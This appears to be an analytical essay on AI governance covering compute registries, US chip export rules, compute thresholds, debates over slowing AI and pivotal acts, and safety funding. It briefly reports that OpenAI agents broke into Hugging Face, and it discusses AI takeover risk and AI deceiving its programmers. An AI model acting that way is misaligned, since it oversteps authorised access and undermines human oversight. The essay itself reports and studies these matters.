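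They described three things governments could do with compute. Reporting rules and a registry of chips would show who can build powerful systems. Subsidies could steer compute toward beneficial projects, such as defences against misuse. Chips could also help enforce rules. A manufacturer might limit how fast chips communicate, so that buyers could not combine them into a cluster big enough for a dangerous training run. Alternatively, several parties might each hold a key needed to start a large run. The secure chips in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* were an early proposal of this kind. Much of this technology still needs basic research, and the co-authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable.

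### Counting the operations

Quantifiability is easiest to see in an example. For most language models, the number of operations in training is about

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation again, which makes six operations in all.

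GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

Nvidia's A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion of these operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip achieved 35 percent of that maximum, a thousand A100s would perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and finish in 33 days.

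An inspector can cross-check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but has no similar check for the skill of its researchers. One estimate comes from the size of the model and its training data, and another from the number of chips and the days they ran. If the developer's reported figures lead to very different estimates, it has made a mistake or used the chips for something else.

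### The export rule of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted China's access to computing power on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required companies to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, would refuse applications by default. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips unless the Americans had a licence.

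A chip had to meet two thresholds to fall under the new control. Covington's *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing* (2022) explains that one was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The other was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it narrowly met both thresholds.

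Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but slower connections, and then with the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. Both were legal to sell to China until October 2023, when the bureau removed connection speed from the criteria for restricting a chip. A precise limit makes it easier for officials to identify which chips to block, but it also makes it easier for engineers to design chips that stay within it.

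The bureau said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights", and that the rule would limit China's ability to do so. Its stated reasons did not include accidents with advanced AI, misaligned systems or a race between laboratories.

### How much did AI risk strategists contribute?

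There were certainly connections. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, founded CSET in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had thought most work on AI policy was stalled, also joined CSET. In 2020 he and Khan argued that the United States and its allies should restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House from 2021 until mid-2022, and Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET researcher, led the National Security Council's work on technology when the rule appeared.

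These connections make it plausible that people close to the field helped shape the rule, and that CSET's maps of the supply chain were useful in writing it. They do not show that the rule would have been much different without this help. Before 2021, Washington had already cut off much of the chip supply of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China. CSET also employed many analysts who focused on ordinary national security, and its advice was useful to officials who had never thought about superintelligence.

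The government's aim is a further reason for doubt. Three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Staying ahead was the goal in itself, even though a large lead could give a careful developer time for safety work. Flynn's short list of recommendations in 2017, by contrast, had included avoiding arms races. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that strategists supplied some of the analysis and people for a policy the government had other reasons to want.

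### A number that triggers scrutiny

Governments have also used compute to decide which models deserve attention. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a developer has extra duties, such as testing or reporting. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls this approach simple but imprecise. The approach relies on the finding that models usually become more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, when developers train them with more compute.

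The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3 needed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government about the largest training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

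In a 2024 essay, Sara Hooker, then head of a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

DeepSeek soon provided a good example of her argument. It reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the European threshold. The training took about two months on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the 2022 export rule. Yet with some further training, V3 became R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public systems.

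Better algorithms are one reason a smaller training run can do so much. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take less than 10<sup>25</sup> in four years. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation) or adapt an existing model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adapting a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For GPT-3, that would occupy the thousand A100s for under eight hours.

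Meanwhile, growing spending on compute pushes more models past any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to catch efficient models but raise it to keep paperwork manageable.

Compute used after training is a more basic difficulty. A model can often answer better if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a threshold might match one above it if its user runs it with enough compute. There are limits, because an older model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute. But a threshold that counted this compute would depend on how each customer uses the model,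 which the developer may not know when it finishes training.

This objection is stronger against thresholds than against control of chips, because running a model for longer also takes chips. Google estimated that running models already accounted for 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. If more of a system's ability comes from how much compute its user has, access to chips matters more, even though the number of operations in training predicts that ability less well.

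Defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that they are very precise. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, considered them one tool among many and wanted regulators to combine them with tests of what a model can do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds on compute and cost may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. It also suggests that stricter duties need better evidence. If developers only have to register their systems, a badly chosen threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies, but a ban on releasing a model would need much stronger support.

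That distinction addresses much of Hooker's criticism, but not the part about dangerous models that stay below the threshold. A threshold identifies the developers with the most compute reasonably well, and they are still likely to build the most capable systems first. But it is a poor guide to which systems might be dangerous, and it becomes less reliable each year after a new ability appears.

### Export controls after 2022

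Controls on chips have both tightened and loosened. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some models' weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but it allowed them again in July. In December it approved sales of the H200, a much better chip that China could not match at scale.

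Other chips reached China illegally. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* put the value of the Nvidia hardware at $2.5 billion. If it had all been eight-chip B300 servers at a little over $500,000 each, that would be almost 40,000 chips. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that two senators asked whether Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had influenced export licences by playing down smuggling.

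Smuggling on this scale doesn't prove that the controls have failed. The Next Web (2026) reported that by June a B300 server cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price. A Chinese developer who had to buy there on a fixed budget would get little more than half as many servers as at the list price. That is a real disadvantage because compute matters so much in AI, although a government that considered AI vital could pay the difference.

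Smugglers exploit a gap in the case for compute, because a crate of servers is easier to hide than a data centre with 20,000 chips. The four properties describe a large cluster better than they describe a chip in transit. Someone has to track chips after they are sold, which is why Sastry and colleagues considered an international registry.

Chinese companies could also avoid importing chips altogether by renting them in other countries. On November 19, 2026, a new rule addressed this. The exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details:

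- The control starts at a total processing score of 12 million, in one data centre or in several that work together.
- Data centres that already provided this much had 90 days to get a licence for continuing.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because of the risk that they will go on to China. Qualifying American companies there are exempt.
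- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, is formally gone.

Each A100 scores 4,992, so a score of 12 million is about 2,400 A100s. By the calculation above, that many could train GPT-3 in two weeks but would need more than a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The limit therefore does more to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model abroad than from running one. Training on that scale works best with chips close together, while a company that only runs a model for customers can spread the work over several unconnected data centres, each below the limit.

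The official purpose had changed little since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule keeps renters from getting around existing restrictions on sensitive technology. The title applies "super intelligence", a term Bostrom had made famous as the name of a danger, to American technology.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang and Nvidia. One of Nvidia's customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, was under investigation for diverting chips to China. Huang had long denied that Nvidia's best chips were reaching China illegally, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

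According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. If that is right, the company that knew most about these chips could not say where all of them were, and a regulator would have struggled to do better unless buyers had to allow inspections.

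The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained about Chinese developers renting American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The rules may well change again. The public can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee had authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary if he did not appear on December 17.

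### Who holds the lever

Controls that keep compute from reckless developers can also be used against anyone else. Sastry and colleagues listed concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. The risk of concentrated power comes partly from the same properties that make compute governable. If one company makes the best chips and a few others rent them out, a government with influence over those companies can decide who gets to build advanced AI. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given Washington that power over much of the world, and both allies and rivals protested against it.

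A government that can stop any large computation can also keep its opponents from using AI, which is a particular concern for anyone who shares Dafoe's fear of robust totalitarianism. Sastry and colleagues suggested exempting small-scale computing from controls, developing monitoring methods that protect privacy, and reviewing the controls periodically. Requiring several parties to approve a large training run would also spread the power, if the parties were really independent.

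Export controls also affect the AI race itself. In the two-team model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise both sides' enmity to 0.75, the safety level stays at 0.4 and the two sides trust each other less. With enmity unchanged, the same controls would raise the safety level to 0.6.

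The model treats each country as one team, but several American companies are only months apart and all of them can buy the best chips. A lead over China gives them time for safety only if they agree to use it that way or their government makes them. Amodei wanted democracies to use their lead for safety, but the export rules don't require it.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit training would rely on the same properties of compute as an embargo does, since each side would have to count the other's chips and check how they were used. CSET's maps and Heim's arguments would be as useful for an agreement as for an embargo. But an embargo gives China a reason to hide its chips and, as Hwang half expected, to build its own supply chain. Hidden chips and a separate supply chain would both be much harder to inspect than the concentrated supply chain of 2022.

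## What technical researchers objected to

Many technical researchers were sceptical of the turn toward governance, partly because an agreement to limit chips could slow AI development, but somebody would still have to work out how to build a safe system. They criticised particular arguments and projects, such as Critch's stories about many interacting systems and the staged release of GPT-2, but their broadest objections applied to almost any attempt at coordination.

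The sceptics held different positions. Yudkowsky and Soares, both of MIRI, thought the world was very unlikely to coordinate well enough to matter. Christiano supported governance and disputed only its priority. In 2020 he told Critch that improving institutions directly was one of the most important things anyone could do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

### Time without a method

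In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. One was that coordination could only delay the danger. Chips are widely available and people keep improving and publishing algorithms, so he expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the strongest developers all held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up.

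Yudkowsky also doubted that researchers would make good use of extra time. They can experiment on weak systems, but some problems, such as deliberate deception of programmers, may appear only in stronger ones. The first system able to kill everyone therefore has to be safe on the first attempt. He thought researchers would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

His objection is therefore much stronger against a short delay than a long one. Someone who is very pessimistic about alignment would gain little from a short delay but has a strong reason to want a very long one. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 3 percent chance each year of finding a reliable method. A two-year delay gives them a 6 percent chance of finding one, and a twenty-year delay gives them 46 percent. If the chance were 20 percent a year, a two-year delay would give them 36 percent.

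In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) noted that relations between countries change and that public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020. One extra year might therefore make it possible to gain several more. She also took seriously an argument for waiting before slowing down. If safety research works better on more advanced systems, and developers can delay for only a limited time, they may do better to save that delay for later.

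Developers can save a delay for the dangerous point only if they can tell when they have reached it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) therefore treats safe development as depending on restraint, progress in safety, and the ability to evaluate risk.

### The pandemic as a test of governments

Many people hoped that a "warning shot", an alarming but survivable AI incident, would make governments act. Soares (2022) argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that COVID-19 had already tested this hope. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do all they could to improve governments' handling of biological risks, as practice for AI.

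Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more contagious or deadly to study them. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, and hardly anyone made money from this research. Yet the US government was still funding it in 2022, there was no prospect of a global ban, and he thought advocates of restrictions had achieved almost nothing. AI has enormous commercial support, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He saw little reason to expect governments to manage AI if they could not manage an easier problem after a real disaster.

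He had some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers would be more senior and more effective next time, but he doubted that advisers have much influence. He thought anyone relying on this reply has to explain why advisers would do so much better in 2041 than in 2021.

Commenters replied that governments do not always do worse on harder problems. Governments had prepared for the Y2K computer bug, reacted forcefully to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons. One commenter thought it mattered more whether a threat could affect decision-makers personally, whether the harm was sudden, and whether a workable response already existed. Another, who was in Britain during the pandemic, had found policy easy to influence. A third noted that American campaigners expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so Soares may have judged the effort too early.

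One of Soares's defenders replied that AI is a harder case than any of these, citing Yudkowsky's point that nuclear bombs, unlike AI, do not produce "streams of gold" that grow until, at some unknown point, they ignite the atmosphere. On this view, governments would find AI easier to control if the dangerous versions were no more profitable than the safe ones.

Soares's example is good evidence that a disaster alone does not produce good policy, but it is one case, and policy later changed. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order fell far short of a global ban. It suggests that governments can respond to a warning, but perhaps too slowly for AI.

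People also have to agree that they have seen a warning. In a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a reader quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot is a conclusion, not a fact. The same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor bug to another. For example, Scott (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano said the surge of mathematical results from AI in October 2026 was, for many people, an "extremely alarming warning shot". But nobody was hurt, and people could just as easily see the results as a triumph.

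Companies may respond even if governments do not, as one of Soares's readers suggested. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is some evidence that warnings can change behaviour. But a brief pause at one company is much less than Soares thought necessary.

### Acting alone

If the capable developers cannot all agree to stop, somebody has to stop them. Yudkowsky called this a "pivotal act", which means using an aligned AI to do something large that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example was burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a recommendation.

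The idea resembles Dewey's 2015 proposal that an AI project might use its system to prevent further risky projects. Yudkowsky also argued that no modest version would work, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every rival. If the task were easy enough for such an AI, people could probably do it already. For example, an AI that posted excellent arguments on Twitter might improve public debate but would not stop another company from building a dangerous system six months later.

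In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepted that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody would eventually build an unsafe one if the world allowed it. But he denied that the first successful developer would therefore have to shut down the others by force. He argued that a company will probably have other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and that it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate every developer.

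Critch thought humanity should have a way to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not plan to build it. He argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. The company has to hire people who tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world, and some of them will later leave and talk about the plan. Rivals then have to fear an attack as well as defeat, which makes them more desperate to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, doubling the enmity between teams halves the safety level that the leader of a close race can maintain.

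In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many people and institutions could together achieve what others wanted from a single act. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a plan can sound less frightening because it is vague, and that he had mentioned burning GPUs to be frank. He added that a political process that ended with drones enforcing a ban would also be frightening, and that somebody would have to control the drones.

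He was right that any complete ban needs enforcement. Critch's distinction still matters, because a company that attacks its rivals on its own judgement gives them more reason to race than a government does by enforcing a law they helped make. But Critch's alternative depends on persuading outsiders in time, which Soares thought unlikely.

The claim that developers can't reach an agreement also depends on how many of them would have to agree. Yudkowsky's statement that GPUs are everywhere is less true of the most advanced chips, which depend on very few suppliers. He granted elsewhere that this might make control more feasible. He still worried that better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs, which is also the main long-term weakness of compute thresholds.

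### Rules for something nobody can define

Even a government willing to regulate may not know what to require, because researchers have no reliable test for properties such as deception. If Yudkowsky is right that some problems stay hidden until a system is dangerous, regulators using the best available tests could still approve a lethal system. On this view, governance has to wait for technical research, so an additional researcher should do technical work.

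Grace replied that regulators don't need to understand an activity to slow it down, and often slow things down by accident. Her most striking example is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban is good evidence that a regulator can hold back valuable research for decades, but it also shows how much harm a badly chosen rule can do.

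Her reply works for a limit on the size of training runs, which officials can enforce without knowing what makes a system safe, but not for a rule that developers may release only safe systems. It partly works for a temporary pause. Officials can start one without a definition of safety, but they need some idea of what would justify ending it.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) is not very worried about a pause that never ends. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks too much regulation would do only a tiny amount of harm compared with too little. That follows if the risk of extinction is substantial, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the risk is negligible.

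### Making enemies

Some researchers worried that asking for regulation would backfire. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, expected it to fail because nearly everybody likes new technology, jobs and cures for diseases. He also thought it would make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies or fools. An alignment method would only help if AI companies used it, so losing their goodwill could do more harm than a failed law.

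Grace noted that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent, and that people who believe this have their own reasons to want caution. She accepted that companies might punish safety researchers for speaking up, but objected to calling such advocacy a betrayal. She added that if safety researchers had to protect their relationships with companies, other people could ask for regulation.

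By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were proposing a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected experts' assessments of their commitments. It was still possible to discuss the subject with these companies after years of public warnings. This is weaker evidence about 2022, when fewer people outside the field were worried and safety researchers had fewer allies.

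A related fear was that advocates would slow down only the people who listened to them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had raised the possibility that careful American companies would fall behind and reckless or foreign ones would develop advanced AI first. Training on stolen or published research could help those companies catch up.

### Why slowing down had seemed unthinkable

Grace published her essay in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. She focused more on explaining why people had so quickly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down than on proving that they should do it. In her experience, people who hoped to design a superintelligence that would save the world thought it was hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She thought the two tasks might be about equally hard.

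She suggested several causes. The phrase "slowing down AI" made people think of terrorism or world government, though it could mean companies agreeing on when to pause. Some people considered a rule worthless if it would miss even one project. Others found AI research fascinating, or hoped that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. She admitted to describing only the people around her, so her account is more useful as a list of possible biases than as a history of the field.

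She listed valuable technologies that people have held back because of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning, to show that restraint is common. Many countries refrain from human cloning even though no treaty binds them all. These examples refute the claim that any profitable technology is inevitable, but cloning never had an industry like AI's behind it.

Grace also questioned whether AI development was an arms race at all. In her simplest game, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is then always the better choice. But suppose that if anyone builds AI, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything, which she also counted as 10 units. A player's average payoffs are:

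| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player does not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so a believable agreement not to build would hold.

With these payoffs, restraint can hold only if the chance of disaster exceeds 45 percent, which is far higher than most AI researchers believed it was. But this threshold depends heavily on treating extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 8 percent. This calculation extends Grace's game and relies on invented payoffs, but it shows that people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether they are in a race.

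Grace made a second model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. A player who works only on safety is certain to lose, but half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. The player should work only on safety, because losing to a safer rival is better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. This holds only if the rival uses the research, which a hostile government might not do.

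In 2022 she tentatively favoured slowing AI down but could "go either way" on particular measures. Her essay mainly showed that the usual reasons for ignoring the question were weaker than people had assumed.

### What the objectors did later

In January 2024, after several years of considering its options, MIRI announced that policy and communications were now its top focus (MIRI, 2024). It explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier development for a very long time.

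MIRI credited ChatGPT and other developments of 2023 with making policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. Its stated objective in 2024 was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November MIRI's technical governance team proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track chips to check compliance.

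This change affects the original argument, but most of that argument still holds. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had written that restraint only delays the deadline unless both hardware and software progress halt worldwide. MIRI proposed something close to such a halt. Greater pessimism about alignment had made a very long delay more attractive, as in the example of a 3 percent chance each year. MIRI had not decided that modest regulation would be enough, and its relative hope for a treaty is not evidence that governments will sign one.

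The change is harder to reconcile with Soares's argument about warning shots, because a popular product had done more to get policymakers talking about extinction than he had expected a disaster to do. But getting them to talk is much easier than getting them to make an enforceable agreement, and he could still be right about the agreement.

Christiano mainly changed his view of how soon the danger might come. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at about even if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped governments would slow it down. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) also summarises Christiano's view that no single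 current approach to alignment has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary that had stolen its methods could race ahead. He acknowledged that few people shared this view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

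His proposal partly answers the objection that time is useless without a method. A year spent on security would make a later pause more practical even if alignment researchers learned nothing in the meantime.

The takeover he fears comes from AI systems pursuing their own goals, the failure that alignment research tries to prevent, so he is not conceding his earlier argument with Critch. He had also always supported better institutions. But each extra year is worth more to alignment researchers when they have less time left, and they cannot gain that year by doing more alignment research.

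## What changed in money, people and institutions

MIRI moved from technical work to policy in 2024, but this was late, and few other technical organisations made the same change. Many of the people who built up AI governance before 2022 came from political science, law or government and had never worked on technical alignment.

### New institutions

The governance programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute started small. *Governing AI* (Creighton, 2018) traces it to a strategy centre that opened in 2015 under Bostrom. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) begins its own history in 2016, with a group at Yale on the global politics of AI. The Oxford programme followed in 2017, and Dafoe founded GovAI as part of the institute in 2018.

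Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records one of the first grants, $299,320 in July 2017. Good Ventures is the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. The grant paid for two research assistants, travel and other expenses while Dafoe spent part of the next year in Oxford. By May 2018 almost a dozen people worked in the Oxford group, but Jade Leung, one of the researchers, told Creighton that they did not yet have policy recommendations robust enough to offer governments.

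GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind and the university would not let him hold both posts. Open Philanthropy later gave the independent GovAI about $2.5 million over two years for research and for training newcomers.

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy made an initial commitment of $55 million over five years to CSET, the research centre at Georgetown. This was about 180 times what it had given Dafoe at Yale. It added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.9 million. CSET grew to more than 50 full-time staff.

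The AI companies also hired people to work on governance. DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society in October 2017. By the end of 2018, OpenAI's policy team included Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. These teams stayed small compared with the companies' engineering staff. According to one estimate from 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind had about ten governance people each.

Career advice changed at about the same time. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people who want to do good with their careers, published a guide by Brundage to AI policy and strategy in June 2017. In early 2019 it argued at greater length that Americans should build expertise in AI policy. On its podcast in 2018, Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the field was still struggling to build a career pipeline. He advised listeners to start from their own skills and interests, since nobody was sure which core problems were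 precise enough to focus on.

None of this advice was to give up technical work. At the end of 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute was advertising two internships, one in AI safety and one in AI policy and governance.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of both kinds of work, so its grants are the best record of how priorities moved. In its 2020 review of governance grantmaking, Muehlhauser listed every AI grant that the hope of improving governance had at least partly motivated, and guessed what fraction of each supported governance. Counting his list by year gives:

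| Year | Over 90% governance | 35–90% | Under 35% | Examples of grants in the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Robin Hanson at George Mason University |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Dafoe at Yale |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Dafoe at Oxford; the Wilson Center |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | CSET |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | GovAI; scholarships; two CNAS projects |

The number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money. The year 2019 had the fewest grants, but they included $55 million for CSET. Grants that only partly funded governance are also hard to count. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Muehlhauser guessed that 35 to 90 percent of it, or $10.5 million to $27 million, counted as governance. Open Philanthropy did not use these guesses in its budgeting.

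His list excludes purely technical grants, but there were large ones throughout the period. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $7.7 million to MIRI in 2020, and another $11.4 million to the Berkeley centre in 2021. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for all AI work from 2015 to 2021 and found growth of about $9 million a year. The line explains only 42 percent of the variation, which is unsurprising when grants to a single think tank can dominate a year's total.

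The 2022 grants can be split more fully. Open Philanthropy's database lists 47 that year under risks from advanced AI, worth $72.3 million. The table sorts them by title, and puts research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under governance because Muehlhauser had classed an earlier grant for that research as governance. Technical safety includes training programmes for alignment researchers and general support for mainly technical organisations.

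| Type of work, 2022 | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 30 | $45.1 million | 62% |
| Governance | 9 | $24.4 million | 34% |
| Forecasting | 3 | $2.4 million | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | $0.4 million | 1% |

If the $13.3 million MIT grant counts as forecasting, governance's share falls to 15 percent. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* divided the grants into "policy" and "non-policy" and counted $62.1 million of non-policy funding for 2022, excluding tests of AI systems. That is close to the table's non-governance total plus the MIT grant, so the two counts differ mostly in how they classify research on trends.

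Most of the money in 2022 went to technical work under either classification, and governance's share had not grown steadily. In both 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy committed more to CSET alone than it did to all governance work in 2022. Spreading the first CSET grant evenly over its five years would give $11 million a year and make the yearly totals much smoother.

The same analysis projected that technical funding, again excluding tests, would fall to $10.8 million in 2024. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants over a year or two, and that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. So technical spending can fall even when a funder is still interested in technical work.

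Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and now gives much larger sums. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving will provide more than half of what the main funders give in 2026, so the field can change direction if a few grantmakers change their minds.

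### Counting people

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), the most widely used headcount, put the field at about 300 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 100 in non-technical work. Its 2025 update raised those estimates to about 600 and 500. The non-technical share therefore rose from a quarter to about 45 percent, with most of that change coming after 2022.

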